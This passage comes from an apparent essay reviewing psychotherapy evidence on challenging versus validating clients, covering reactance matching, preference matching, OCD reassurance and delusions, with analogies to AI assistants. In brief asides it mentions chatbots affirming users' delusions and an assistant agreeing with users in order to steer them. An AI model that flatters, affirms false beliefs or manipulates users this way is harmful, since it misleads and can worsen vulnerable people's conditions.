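The two largest correlations fit the theory poorly, because good technique went with more talk both for and against change. Open questions and reflections probably get people to talk more overall. Using shares instead of raw counts corrects for this, and the links from technique to change talk and from change talk to behaviour then both hold, but weakly. If both links were causal, raising the share of method-consistent remarks by one standard deviation would reduce risky behaviour by about 0.02 standard deviations through change talk (.11 × .16), which would be of little use to a clinic.

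Two other parts of the theory had less support. The amount of change talk didn't predict outcome, and the evidence didn't show that a counsellor's empathy and general attitude improve results in their own right. Those qualities did help to explain why the links in the chain were stronger in some studies than in others. Magill and colleagues want researchers to test the role of empathy in ordinary clinics, because counsellors in trials may all be too empathic for the differences between them to show.

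The results for sustain talk, in which clients argue for the status quo, are the most relevant to challenge. Rule-breaking was correlated with more sustain talk, and clients who argued this way did worse. But as with resistance in the trials, sustain talk may only reflect what the client already intended to do. Rule-breaking also includes both a worried "please see a doctor" and an accusation of lying, so we can't learn much about either from the correlation.

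### Skilled counsellors who broke the rules

Moyers, Miller and Hendrickson (2005) asked whether the effect of rule-breaking depends on who does it. They used audiotapes from a trial of training methods, in which counsellors spoke with real clients. The counsellors had applied for training in motivational interviewing and varied unusually widely in skill. Coders rated each client's engagement, meaning how far they cooperated, showed emotion and disclosed personal matters.

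Clients' engagement was unrelated to how often counsellors followed or broke the method's rules, but strongly related to the counsellors' empathy, warmth, respect for the client's autonomy and apparent genuineness. Surprisingly, clients became more engaged when socially skilled counsellors confronted them, warned them or gave unsolicited advice, but not when less skilled counsellors did the same.

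This result is more credible because the group that found it included Miller, who had earlier linked confrontation to heavier drinking. Genuineness may explain the result, since a counsellor who is worried about a client and says so is being more honest than one who manoeuvres the client into voicing the worry. The Oregon probation officers seem to have had the opposite problem. Coders found them less genuine after the workshop than before, and the officers explained that the new style felt unnatural.

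The study has two important limits. First, the skilled counsellors generally avoided breaking the rules, so the finding concerns occasional lapses by people who usually listened. Drug and Alcohol Findings warns against taking it as permission for shaming or sarcasm. Second, the study measured engagement during the session. Nobody knows whether these clients went on to drink less, and showing emotion in therapy doesn't always lead to a better result.

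Evidence on symptoms comes from research on Socratic questioning, in which a therapist asks questions that help a client test a belief. A therapist might ask the woman whose sister has gone silent what else could explain three weeks without a reply, and what she would expect to see if the contempt were real. The therapist is challenging her belief, but she has to supply the answer.

Braun and colleagues (2015) studied cognitive therapy for depression and found that Socratic questioning in a session predicted how much the client's symptoms had improved by the next one. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, the result held after the researchers controlled for the quality of the relationship, so a good relationship alone doesn't seem to explain it. The questions also came before the improvement, so the improvement can't have caused them. But a client who is already recovering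 may find it easier to answer such questions, and therapists may ask more of them as a result.

Vittorio, Braun and colleagues (2021) call this evidence "initial", and their later analysis of which clients benefit also included only 55 adults. A follow-up by Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues, *Using Socratic questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction*, reports evidence that the questions work by changing how clients think. Therapists find the skill hard to learn. A common mistake is "provided discovery", in which the therapist tells the client what conclusion to reach, perhaps phrased as a question.

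### Two ways to disagree

Unlike counts, conversation analysis shows how a disagreement unfolds from one remark to the next. Researchers closely read transcripts that include pauses, laughter and changes of voice. The samples are small, though, and the studies seldom measure whether the client got better.

Weiste found that clients reacted differently to the two kinds of disagreement in her recordings. When therapists disagreed supportively, they looked for common ground and treated the client as the authority on the client's own experience. Clients then confirmed what they had said and went into more detail. When therapists disagreed unsupportively, they claimed to know the client's experience better than the client did. Clients became irritated or angry, and eventually therapist and client had to talk about their relationship instead of the original problem.

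Both occur in a single session that Voutilainen, Peräkylä and Ruusuvuori (2010) analysed in detail in *Misalignment as a Therapeutic Resource*. The client, who had been depressed, was in the second year of a two-year cognitive therapy. She had decided to skip a job interview and arrived saying that everything made her anxious. For the first 20 minutes the therapist gave her very little sympathy and asked factual questions, such as whether she was more anxious than depressed.

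The client said home felt safe and good. The therapist asked whether she was really saying that she would feel good "for real" if she drew the curtains. This question comes close to unsupportive disagreement because it casts doubt on her account of her own feelings. The client conceded a little ("not necessarily"), then immediately described days off when staying at home did make her feel good. In effect, the therapist's scepticism led her to argue for staying at home.

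The therapist then changed course. When the client wondered whether her partner was disappointed in her, the therapist asked if she felt that pressure from the therapist too. The client admitted she did, a little. The therapist said she wasn't disappointed, but could be sorry for the client if the client felt bad about missing the interview. The client described her mixed feelings, partly regret and partly relief, only after this exchange.

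Later the client complained that some people think only losers give in, and implied that the therapist thought so too. The therapist replied that giving something up is "a terribly contradictory thing", described the fear and second thoughts that come with it, and said she had some experience of this herself. Her reply is a good example of supportive disagreement because it acknowledges the struggle without agreeing that skipping the interview was right.

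The repair was only partial. The client kept returning to her anxiety and changed the subject when the therapist suggested that the blame she felt from others came from within. But the therapist had learned something her factual questions hadn't uncovered, and she hadn't taken back her doubts about the decision.

Guxholli, Voutilainen and Peräkylä (2021), in *Safeguarding the Therapeutic Alliance*, found that other therapists did much the same. They recorded 18 sessions of psychoanalytic therapy with two therapist-client pairs in Albania and used an existing scale that ranks therapists' remarks from combative to collaborative. Corrections and challenges are nearer the combative end. Remarks that follow the client's line of thought, such as summarising what the client means or finishing the client's sentence, are at the collaborative end.

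The therapists made 32 of these collaborative remarks in the middle of a disagreement. In one session, a therapist asked a man why he still needed therapy. He answered that it wasn't exactly necessary, she flatly rejected this, and he retreated to saying that he liked coming. As the disagreement continued, the therapist used a collaborative remark to ease the tension before returning to her question. She didn't change her position, though therapists in some other schools do. In emotion-focused therapy, for example, when a client objects, the therapist usually backs down and adopts the client's view.

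The scale describes the form of a remark, and a remark that is collaborative in form can still be part of an argument. As with chatbots, tone is distinct from stance. A therapist who finishes a client's sentence sounds cooperative whether or not she accepts what he is telling her.

### When challenge went well

Therapists have firm views on when to challenge patients. For *Confronting Patients* (2017), Moeseneder, Figlioli and Caspar interviewed 15 therapists at a clinic in Bern, Switzerland, about confrontation, which they defined as drawing attention to a discrepancy. The therapists rated how confrontational they were on a scale of 1 to 100, and their answers ranged from 10 to 70. The therapists' agreement with one another proves little, because they were volunteers with a shared training from one clinic, where the researchers also worked. Their advice is most useful where it can be compared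 with recordings.

**A good alliance beforehand.** Nearly all of them said that a therapist must secure the relationship before confronting a client, so that the client doesn't take it as an attack. There is also strong evidence linking a good alliance to better outcomes in general. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 samples with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of .278 between alliance and outcome. The correlation was almost the same for therapy over the internet (.275). It accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes, and some of it must reflect patients who like their therapist because they already feel better. But Kadur and colleagues cite a study in which therapists who formed stronger alliances on average also got better results, which suggests that therapists contribute to the link too.

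A strong alliance doesn't require a therapist to share the client's beliefs. The questionnaires measure whether the two respect each other and agree on what to work on. The woman with the silent sister could give her therapist top marks on both even if he tells her every week that she may be wrong about the contempt.

A good alliance may not prevent strain either. Moeseneder, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of confrontations by therapists on impairment and utilization of the therapeutic alliance*, coded videos of 77 therapies for confrontations and for ruptures, which are strains or breakdowns in the alliance. Sessions with more confrontation had more rupture when the alliance had recently improved, the opposite of what one would expect if a good relationship simply made confrontation easier to take. Perhaps therapists press harder once therapy is going well, or clients feel safe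 enough to object. In either case, a rupture does not necessarily mean the therapist was wrong to confront the client.

The Bern therapists wanted a client to be moderately stirred up when challenged, since someone who feels nothing has little reason to reconsider. Hayes and Strauss (1998), whose study is in Kadur's review, found some evidence for this. Among 30 people in cognitive therapy for depression, those who went through temporary instability improved more (r = .46), and so did those whose therapists gave more support and helped steady them.

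Judging when to challenge a client depends on reading the client's reaction, which is difficult. The therapists took irritation and uncertainty as signs that a confrontation was working, and anger, fear and shame as signs that it had gone wrong. Silence could mean either reflection or withdrawal. The therapists needed clients only to think about the challenge, not to agree with it, and they saw agreeing too quickly as a bad sign. How readily a client gives in is therefore a poor measure of whether a challenge worked.

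Therapists can link a challenge to something the client wants. In one of the examples from Bern, a therapist tells a client with social phobia that she has a theory that one part of the client dreads rejection while another longs for company, and she asks for the client's opinion. Both the dread and the longing are the client's, so the therapist isn't setting her own wishes against the client's. She also presents the theory as a suggestion that the client can reject. Some of the therapists also prepare clients by explaining early on why therapy can be painful. One spends the first four or five sessions telling clients, in effect, "I will hurt you, I will confront you."

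Flückiger and colleagues give an example of restoring the link when a client has lost it. A man in treatment for anxiety calls his thought diary "damned silly stuff" and asks the therapist just to tell him what to do. The therapist wants them to work out a shared understanding first, and asks whether the silly part is the diary or the thoughts in it. The man turns out to be afraid to look honestly at a wilder side of himself that he gave up when he married, and the therapist thinks to ask whether his wife reads the diary. If the therapist had insisted on the homework or dropped it, they might never have found out what was in the way. The evidence for this condition is mostly clinical examples and opinion, and none of these studies isolated its effect.

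Repair afterwards is the condition with the most direct evidence. In the 77 Bern therapies, confrontations tended to occur together with ruptures and attempts to resolve them. Clients whose therapists used confrontation as part of such an attempt had significantly better outcomes than clients whose therapists tried to repair the rupture without it or didn't try at all. In this kind of confrontation, the discrepancy to be discussed is the strain between therapist and client. For example, the therapist might point out that the client went quiet when the job interview came up, and ask, "Did I annoy you?"

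The comparison doesn't prove that confrontation improved the repair, because therapists who can raise such a subject calmly are probably better in other ways, and clients who can bear to discuss it may have had better prospects from the start. But the result makes it hard to argue that therapists should respond to every strain by soothing the client and moving on.

The interviewed therapists described several ways to repair a confrontation that had gone wrong. Some ask where else in life the client has felt hurt like this. Others explain what they were trying to do, or apologise and take the blame. In the social phobia example, the client responds to the therapist's theory by denying that company matters much. The therapist apologises for having misunderstood and drops her wording, but still asks how the client would describe the two parts that don't seem to agree.

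## Matching a therapist's style to the client

The therapists in those recordings adjusted to each client during therapy. Other researchers have tried to predict at the start which style will suit a client, either by measuring a trait or by asking the client. The best-studied trait is reactance, the tendency to resist being told what to do. Clients high in reactance seem to do better with a less directive therapist, but the large reported effect comes from a small set of overlapping studies and is probably an overestimate. When clients get the treatment they ask for, the average benefit is smaller and fewer of them drop out, but there is little evidence that this applies to a choice between warmth and challenge.

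### Reactance and directive therapists

Researchers who match by reactance are interested in people who resist pressure habitually, not just in the moment. Beutler, Harwood and colleagues (2011) describe habitual resisters in *Resistance/Reactance Level* as stubborn, with a history of trouble taking direction and working in groups.

Some researchers have measured reactance with questionnaires, often scales from the MMPI, a long-established personality test. Others had observers rate videotaped sessions, or measured anger instead. Beutler and colleagues concede that these measures agree poorly, so a client who counts as reactant in one study might not in another.

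They define a directive therapist as one who sets the pace and direction of therapy and acts as the main agent of change. Teaching, choosing topics, setting homework and interpreting what a client says can all be directive. In some studies, observers rated how directive each therapist was. In others, the researchers inferred it from the type of treatment, so behaviour therapy counted as directive and motivational interviewing did not.

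*Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* (Beutler, Edwards and Someah, 2018) pooled 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients. Highly reactant patients did better with a reflective, nondirective therapist than with a directive one (d = 0.79). Patients low in reactance did better with a directive therapist, though the difference was smaller.

This d compares good fit with poor fit. The figures below are invented to show how it works.

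| Invented average improvement, in standard deviations | Directive therapist | Nondirective therapist |
|---|---|---|
| **Highly reactant clients** | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| **Clients low in reactance** | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The two good fits (1.0 and 0.8) average 0.9 and the two poor fits (0.2 and 0.6) average 0.4, so the matching effect is 0.5. But if half of a clinic's clients are highly reactant and the clinic gives everyone a nondirective therapist, its clients will improve by 0.8 on average. Measuring everyone's reactance and matching them to therapists would raise that only to 0.9. A large matching effect therefore means that clients with a poor fit improve much less than those with a good fit, but a clinic might avoid most of that loss by using the better single style for everyone.

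### Angry drinkers and Project MATCH

Much of the evidence comes from Project MATCH, the large alcohol trial that found similar results for its three treatments. Its researchers designed it to find out which clients suit which treatment. *Matching alcoholism treatments to client heterogeneity* reports that, of the 21 client attributes they tested, anger produced the most consistent match. As they had predicted, angry clients did better in the treatment based on motivational interviewing than in cognitive behavioural therapy or twelve-step counselling, one year and three years later.

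When a trial tests so many attributes, some matches will appear by chance. A match based on the severity of clients' psychiatric problems appeared in the first year but was gone by the third. The anger match is more credible because the researchers predicted it and it lasted. But the treatments differed in many ways, so the trial could not show which feature of the motivational treatment suited angry clients.

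In Karno and Longabaugh's *Less directiveness by therapists improves drinking outcomes of reactant clients* (2005), observers used the trial's videotapes to rate how reactant 141 clients were and how directive their therapists were. Clients with medium or high reactance drank more over the following year if their therapists were more directive, but directiveness made no difference for clients low in reactance. The therapist behaviours that best predicted drinking among reactant clients were interpreting, confronting and introducing topics.

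Karno, Longabaugh and Herbeck (2009), in *Patient reactance as a moderator of the effect of therapist structure*, tried to repeat the result with 247 other patients from the trial. It held at a site that offered aftercare to people who had just finished residential or intensive day treatment, but not at three sites where the therapy was the whole treatment. At those three sites, a more structured approach was slightly better overall. Karno and colleagues suggest that people starting treatment expect some instruction, while people leaving an intensive programme may expect more freedom. This is a guess made after seeing the results, but if it is right, the same stubborn client could need a different approach a few weeks later.

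These analyses also have the same weakness as the correlation between confrontation and drinking in Miller's 1993 trial, because nobody assigned therapists to be more or less directive.

### Directing and disagreeing

Directiveness is about who is in control, so it differs from disagreement. A therapist could tell the woman with the silent sister, "You're right, it's contempt, so block her number tonight and write down how you feel every morning." That would endorse her belief and be highly directive. Asking "What else might explain three weeks of silence?" would challenge her belief but leave her to decide what to do.

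The studies partly mix up directiveness and confrontation. The 2005 analysis counted confrontation as one of the directive behaviours. In 2009, observers rated only whether therapists took the lead by teaching, giving information or controlling the topic, and at the aftercare site reactant clients still did worse with therapists who did this more. Being controlled seems enough to put such clients off, even when nobody contradicts them. Saitz, in *Talking With Patients Resistant to Changing Their Drinking*, takes the 2005 result as a reason to avoid giving resistant patients information and advice, and to spend most of the time listening. If the findings carry over to assistants, a reactant user needs fewer instructions and more questions, but not necessarily more agreement.

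### Why the effect is probably smaller

An effect of about 0.8 would be remarkable in a field where most therapies work about equally well. The 2011 analysis by Beutler and colleagues lists its studies one by one, so readers can trace the number to its sources. It pooled 12 studies with 1,102 patients and found d = 0.82, although *Compendium of Treatment Adaptations* (Norcross and Wampold, 2013) gives 0.76 for the same studies. The 2018 update has only one more study and 106 more patients, so it probably relies on mostly the same evidence.

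The individual effects range from 0.14 to 1.40. Four of the 12 entries are Karno and Longabaugh's analyses of Project MATCH, and they include more than half of the patients. Beutler and colleagues entered them separately because the measures and samples differed, but many patients probably appear more than once. The four analyses average about 1.0 when weighted by sample size, and the other eight entries average about 0.64.

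Beutler, who has promoted this kind of matching since the 1980s, co-wrote five of those eight studies. The other three found effects of 0.14, 0.52 and 0.64. Two studied only patients with borderline personality disorder and treated the diagnosis as a sign of resistance, so they couldn't compare reactant patients with others. The third measured the quality of patients' relationships, which isn't obviously the same as reactance.

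The published confidence intervals also look wrong. For the smallest effect, from a trial with 62 patients, the analysis gives a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.17. The usual formula would give roughly -0.4 to 0.6 for a trial of that size.

A recent experiment adds to the doubt that a client's traits predict which style will suit them. In *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters*, Besser and Zeigler-Hill (2026) randomly assigned 972 adults in Israel to read about a therapist who responded to a client either with validation or in a more directive, challenging way. They expected people high in narcissistic rivalry, a tendency to become antagonistic when their status is threatened, to react especially badly to the challenging reply. These people reported more resistance in general, but the difference between the two replies was no greater for them than for anyone else. The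 study measured rivalry, not reactance, and participants read about a therapist rather than receiving therapy. Still, it is one of the few tests that assigned the style at random and measured the trait separately.

Some people probably do respond worse to control than others, but the true matching effect is likely to be well below 0.8.

### Matching to what clients ask for

Swift, Callahan, Cooper and Parkin (2018) pooled studies that compared clients whose therapy matched their preferences with clients whose therapy did not. *Psychotherapy Preferences of Laypersons and Mental Health Professionals* (Cooper, Norcross and colleagues, 2019) reports the results, which cover 51 studies and more than 16,000 clients. Matched clients had better outcomes (d = 0.28), which would put the average matched client ahead of about 61% of unmatched clients. Unmatched clients had 1.79 times the odds of dropping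 out. If 30 in 100 unmatched clients dropped out, about 19 in 100 matched clients would.

The effect on dropout is the more useful of the two, since clients can't benefit from sessions they don't attend. But most of the studies were about choosing between whole treatments, such as therapy or medication. Cooper, van Rijn and colleagues (2021) note in *Activity Preferences in Psychotherapy* that the few studies of preferences about what happens within a treatment found no significant effect.

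They also point out that the pooled figures combine the benefit of a suitable treatment with the benefit of having a choice, or of seeing a therapist make an effort. Researchers can separate these by asking patients for a preference and then ignoring it when they assign treatment. *The Impact of Matching to Psychotherapy Preference on Engagement* reports a trial in which patients with advanced cancer named the programme they wanted, knowing that their answer would not affect which one they got. Any advantage for those who got their preferred programme would then come from the match and not from choosing. A user who adjusts an assistant always gets to choose, so she might benefit from choosing even if the style she picks doesn't help her.

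### What people choose between warmth and challenge

Clients can state their style preferences directly on the Cooper-Norcross Inventory of Preferences. It has 18 pairs of opposites, such as "Focus on specific goals" and "Not focus on specific goals", and clients mark which they prefer and how strongly, on a scale from 3 for one to -3 for the other. The answers produce four scores, which cover whether the therapist or client should lead, how emotionally intense the sessions should be, whether to focus on the past or the present, and whether the therapist should offer warm support or focused challenge (Heinze, Weck and Kühne, 2022, *Assessing Patient Preferences*).

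The scale for warmth and challenge has five items, so scores run from 15 (all warmth) to -15 (all challenge). A score of at least 4 in either direction counts as a strong preference. The first three rows of the table come from the 2019 survey and the last from the 2021 study.

| Who answered | Strongly prefer warm support | Strongly prefer focused challenge |
|---|---|---|
| General public, UK and US (1,305) | 23.2% | 25.4% |
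| Other volunteers from outside the profession (228) | 19.0% | 22.6% |
| Mental health professionals (615) | 25.9% | 20.9% |
| Clients about to start therapy in the UK (458) | 9.4% | 33.0% |

The public splits about evenly, and roughly half have no strong preference. People about to start therapy lean towards challenge, perhaps because they have already decided something has to change. Women wanted more warmth on average than men in all the non-professional groups.

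The professionals answered as clients, so the table doesn't show how they think they should treat others. They differed little from the public on warmth but a lot on who should lead. About 40% of the public strongly wanted the therapist to lead, compared with 10% of professionals. A therapist who offers clients the style she would like herself may leave many of them wanting more guidance.

The scale also mixes tone with stance. One of the general public's strongest preferences on the inventory was for a therapist who is supportive rather than confrontational. That item averaged 1.7, but the average total for the five items was -0.13, so people must have leaned slightly towards challenge across the other four. *Group Psychological Treatment Preferences of Individuals Living With Chronic Disease* reports a similar pattern among 207 people who rated what they wanted from a group leader on a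 scale of 1 to 7. "Be supportive" averaged 5.32, while "Support my behavior unconditionally" averaged 3.01.

Many people apparently want someone with a supportive manner who will still question them, and a single slider from warm to challenging can't offer that combination. This mixed preference may also be why the scale is unreliable. Its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly a scale's items correlate with each other, has ranged from 0.55 to 0.63, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

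### Whether the choice predicts benefit

The 2021 study followed 470 clients at a low-cost British clinic, where 179 trainees practised five related kinds of therapy. Trainees in person-centred therapy, for example, learned to let the client lead, while those in transactional analysis learned to give direction and challenge outdated beliefs. Supervisors rated how well each therapy suited clients with different preferences. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how poorly each client's therapy matched what the client had asked for.

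Poor fit did not predict less improvement on any of six questionnaires, or a weaker alliance at the tenth session. But clients who had asked for challenge improved more on four of the six questionnaires, whichever therapy they received. For two clients who both start at 13 on a 27-point depression questionnaire, the researchers' model predicts that by session 20 a client with a preference score of 10 towards warmth will have improved by 4.3 points, and one with a score of 10 towards challenge by 7.9.

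Cooper and colleagues suggest that clients who ask for challenge may be readier to change, or may have more specific problems that are easier to solve and measure. In either case, the preference would predict who improves, but clients who want warmth wouldn't necessarily do better with challenge.

The absence of a matching effect is not very strong evidence either. The five therapies had a lot in common, and nobody recorded how the trainees behaved. The trainees could also see their clients' answers. If a trainee saw that her client wanted more challenge and provided it, she would have removed the mismatch that the researchers were trying to study. The clinic had no data on dropout, the outcome that accommodating preferences has improved most.

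### Measured needs and stated wants

A clinician who matches by reactance measures the client's reactance and decides how to adapt the therapy, whereas matching by preference lets the client decide, and the client may choose what feels best rather than what will help. *A new therapy for each patient* (2018) accordingly treats reactance and preferences as separate grounds for adapting therapy.

Little is known about whether clients usually prefer the style that the trait research recommends for them. Reactant clients may well ask to take the lead, and the research recommends letting them. But Heinze and colleagues found only small correlations between 969 people's preferences and their personality, anxiety and attachment to others. Although they didn't measure reactance, their results suggest that a clinician can't infer much about people's preferences from their traits, or the reverse.

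Clients may also misjudge themselves. Beutler and colleagues observe that people rarely see themselves as oppositional, and tend to blame their circumstances or the therapy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that matching may work best for people whose stated preferences agree with their less conscious ones, and that people new to therapy may know less about what will suit them. The 2019 survey raises the more worrying possibility that a client may unconsciously be trying to recreate a relationship that harmed them.

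A good relationship doesn't prove that the client is benefiting either. Findings' *Alcohol matrix* describes an American study of clients dependent mainly on alcohol or cocaine. Some counsellors built good relationships with clients and got better results, but the very best relationship builders were not, on average, the most effective.

Matching style to a trait can mean giving a client something he would never have requested. Beutler and colleagues describe Ray, a 34-year-old cocaine user whose lawyer had sent him to therapy and who sat through the first two sessions in sullen silence. His therapist told him that he wasn't yet strong enough to face parts of his relationships, and encouraged him to avoid saying anything personal. Ray disliked being thought weak and began to open up. The therapist had encouraged his silence to get him to talk. An assistant that agreed with users to get them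 to do the opposite would be manipulating them.

Therapists have more honest ways to handle a preference that seems unwise. Norcross and Wampold recommend that they accommodate strong preferences where it is ethical and practical, but tell the client about any doubts so that the two can decide together. Cooper and colleagues advise therapists to ask clients who strongly want support why they want it. A therapist could tell the woman that he will be gentle about her sister, as she has asked, but that he would still like to talk about what else the silence might mean. She would get the tone she wanted and could still decline to discuss the question. Someone choosing a setting, or one chatbot over another, usually has no such conversation.

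## The harm done when helpers go along with a client's beliefs

Giving people the reassurance they ask for can keep them ill. This harm is best measured in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and childhood anxiety, because researchers have run trials of treatments that train relatives to stop going along with the symptoms. For delusions and doubtful memories, the evidence of harm comes mostly from clinical experience, surveys, case files and experiments on healthy people. Dementia is the main exception, since carers widely accept that they needn't correct every false belief.

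### Why reassurance wears off

People with OCD have unwanted, frightening thoughts and feel driven to do things that relieve the fear, such as washing, checking or asking for reassurance. Suppose a man with OCD drives over a bump and thinks he may have hit a cyclist. His wife was in the passenger seat, so he asks her. She tells him, truthfully, that it was a pothole, and he feels better. An hour later he wonders whether she was looking at her phone. He asks again, this time about exactly where she was looking, and her answer gives him something new to doubt.

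*The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* sets out the usual explanation. His wife's answer makes an accident seem less likely and passes some of the responsibility to her, because she has reassured him about the road. Both bring relief, so he is more likely to ask next time. But because he asked, he doesn't learn that the fear would have faded without an answer.

Salkovskis and Kobori (2015), in *Reassuringly calm*, asked 153 people with OCD, 50 with panic disorder and 52 healthy people what happens after someone reassures them. All three groups felt better at first. In the two anxious groups, the discomfort and the urge to ask again later returned, while the healthy group had no significant rebound. People who sought reassurance most often reported the largest return of anxiety.

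These were memories of past episodes, so they may be inaccurate. They are better evidence that doubt returns after reassurance than that each round makes it stronger. In *Carer's perception of and reaction to reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, 42 people with OCD and their carers also agreed that reassurance worked only temporarily. How often carers gave it depended on how carefully the person with OCD sought it, not on how severe the symptoms were.

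People with OCD can also seek reassurance from a search engine or chatbot instead of a relative. *Digital reassurance seeking in OCD* (Karr, 2026) describes clients who find creative ways to ask ChatGPT whether they might have harmed someone. They may prefer this to asking a relative because they are ashamed of the question.

### Families that accommodate

Clinicians call the wife's part in this family accommodation. It covers anything relatives do to take part in the symptoms or arrange life around them, such as waiting for a child to finish a ritual or keeping him away from whatever triggers it. Pellegrini, Tardivo and colleagues (2025), in *Pooled frequency meta-analysis of family-accommodation (FA) in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD)*, combined 39 studies and found that 93% of carers accommodated at least once a week and 48% daily. Reassurance was the most common form. Many relatives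 are afraid to refuse, and some parents give in because they expect an aggressive outburst. Clinicians accommodate too, for example by avoiding a subject to spare the patient distress or protect their rapport.

Families tend to accommodate more when a patient's OCD is worse. *Family accommodation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Hermida-Barros et al., 2024) pooled 108 studies with 8,928 patients and found a correlation of .42 between accommodation and severity, which means either one accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. Accommodation could be making patients worse, but severe OCD could also be leading families to accommodate more, since patients with severe OCD ask more questions and have more rituals for their families to wait through.

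Other results from the same analysis favour this second explanation. Patients whose families accommodated a lot before treatment improved as much as the rest. Accommodation also fell sharply when therapists treated only the patient, more than it did in family treatment. Pellegrini and colleagues conclude that accommodation may be largely a by-product of OCD. They worry that blaming relatives for the illness will make them feel guilty without helping the patient.

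That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. If treatment quickly reduces accommodation in every family, the level before treatment may not predict improvement, even if accommodation had been keeping the patient ill. Pellegrini and colleagues also found no link between the frequency of accommodation and severity, but they compared averages from whole studies. When nearly every family accommodates every week, frequency varies little, so a link with severity would be hard to detect.

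### Training parents to stop

A better test is to change what relatives do and see whether the patient improves. Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE) does this with parents, and the therapist never meets the child. A Dutch trial protocol, *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, describes the 12 weekly sessions. Parents first learn to respond supportively, by acknowledging that the child is frightened and expressing confidence that the child can cope. They then list the ways they accommodate and pick one to change. They tell the child about the plan in a letter, stick to it, and choose another target once the first change has held.

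Suppose a girl asks her father every night to promise that nobody will break in. Under such a plan, he might write that he knows bedtime is scary for her, that he keeps answering the same question, and that from Monday he will answer it once. When she asks again on Monday, he could say, "I can see you're scared, and I know you can get through this." He validates her fear without answering again or telling her she is being silly.

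Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to SPACE or to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In the CBT group, therapists treated only the children. This noninferiority trial tested whether SPACE was worse than CBT by more than a margin fixed in advance, and found that it was not, whether parents, children or independent assessors did the rating. According to Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior*, 87.5% of the SPACE children and 75.5% of the CBT children improved significantly, and the assessors didn't know which treatment each child had received.

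It is striking that children can improve this much without seeing a therapist. But the trial had no untreated group, so the evidence for SPACE depends on earlier evidence that CBT works. Lebowitz also developed SPACE and has received royalties from its publisher.

The trial doesn't fully isolate the effect of accommodation either. Parents in the SPACE group learned to be supportive as well as to stop accommodating, and either change could have helped. Accommodation fell in both groups and fell further with SPACE, but the trial did not establish that SPACE reduced anxiety more than CBT. If accommodation were the main thing keeping these children anxious, one might expect their anxiety to have fallen more with SPACE. Still, the result is good evidence that parents can stop accommodating without making their children worse, as many parents fear they will.

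Support matters to the person asking for reassurance. In *How Do I Say This?* (Neal and Radomsky, 2019), people did a kitchen task, with a partner watching, that was designed to make them worry about safety. They then asked the partner for reassurance. Half of the 102 partners declined to give it, as therapists often advise, and the other half offered support that encouraged coping. People found the supportive reply much more helpful than the refusal (d = 1.22). They also asked for reassurance somewhat less often when they got support (d = 0.33), though a difference that small could be chance in a study this size.

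Salkovskis and Kobori warn that simply telling people to stop asking for reassurance could harm patients and their families, because reassurance is the only solution available to someone with untreated OCD.

### Neither arguing with a delusion nor agreeing

A delusion is a fixed, false belief that someone holds despite evidence against it. *Should you argue with someone's delusions?*, from the British charity Rethink Mental Illness, recommends against arguing because contradiction can escalate conflict and make the person feel threatened. A man who thinks his family is plotting against him may take their denials as part of the plot.

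Agreeing with a client's delusion can also do harm. If a helper confirms his belief, he may act on it, for example by confronting a neighbour or leaving home. Agreeing also makes it harder for the helper to raise doubts later, since she would have to admit that she had been humouring him. Clinicians have the same worry about chatbots that affirm users' delusions. The advice against agreeing rests on reasoning and cases, because an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a trial in which therapists agreed with patients' delusions.

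In a notorious experiment that began in 1959, the American psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three psychiatric patients who each believed he was Christ, hoping that the contradiction would shake their beliefs. They quarrelled, but each explained away the others' claims. Rokeach then tried going along with their delusions, sending two of the men letters in the names of authority figures, including one man's imaginary wife, to steer their behaviour. After two years all three were still deluded, and Rokeach later apologised for manipulating them.

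For a long time clinicians avoided discussing delusions at all, but CBT for psychosis changed that. *The long-term effectiveness of cognitive behavior therapy for psychosis* describes therapist and patient working together to understand the patient's experiences, cope with the distress and consider less frightening explanations.

A hypothetical patient believes that his neighbours listen to him through his smoke alarm. His therapist might begin by saying, "If I thought someone was listening to me at home, I'd struggle to sleep too." She asks what first made him suspicious, and he says the light on the alarm blinks when he is on the phone. She asks how sure he is, and he says 90%. She asks whether the light ever blinks when he isn't talking, and he says he has never looked. They agree that he will sit quietly under the alarm for ten minutes that evening and write down what he sees.

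The word "if" lets her validate the fear without endorsing the belief, as in the NHS example of Bill, whose friend hadn't phoned. It is harder if he asks whether she believes him. She could disagree honestly, without having to win an argument, by answering, "I believe you're frightened. I'm not convinced it's the neighbours, and I'd like us to find out."

### How much cognitive therapy helps with delusions

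The average benefit of cognitive behavior therapy (CBT) for delusions is small. *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect* (Mehl, Werner and Lincoln, 2015) pooled trials that had measured delusions separately from other symptoms. CBT beat usual care by 0.27 standard deviations at the end of treatment. Compared with other active treatments, its advantage was 0.16 at the end of treatment and had disappeared by follow-up (-0.04), and neither figure was statistically significant.

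In a commentary on the paper, Laws (2016) argued that even the advantage over usual care was doubtful. The pattern of results suggested that about four trials with disappointing findings were never published, and adding estimates for them nearly halved the effect. A *Corrigendum* (2019) to the original paper later corrected one trial's result and the labels for which trials had used blind assessors. Those labels matter because assessors who know a patient has had therapy may see improvement that isn't there.

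The argument was part of a longer dispute over whether advocates had oversold the treatment. In *What's really wrong with cognitive behavioral therapy for psychosis?*, Thomas (2015) describes critics who first found no evidence of benefit in well-conducted trials and later conceded a small benefit. Meanwhile, British guidelines kept recommending the therapy.

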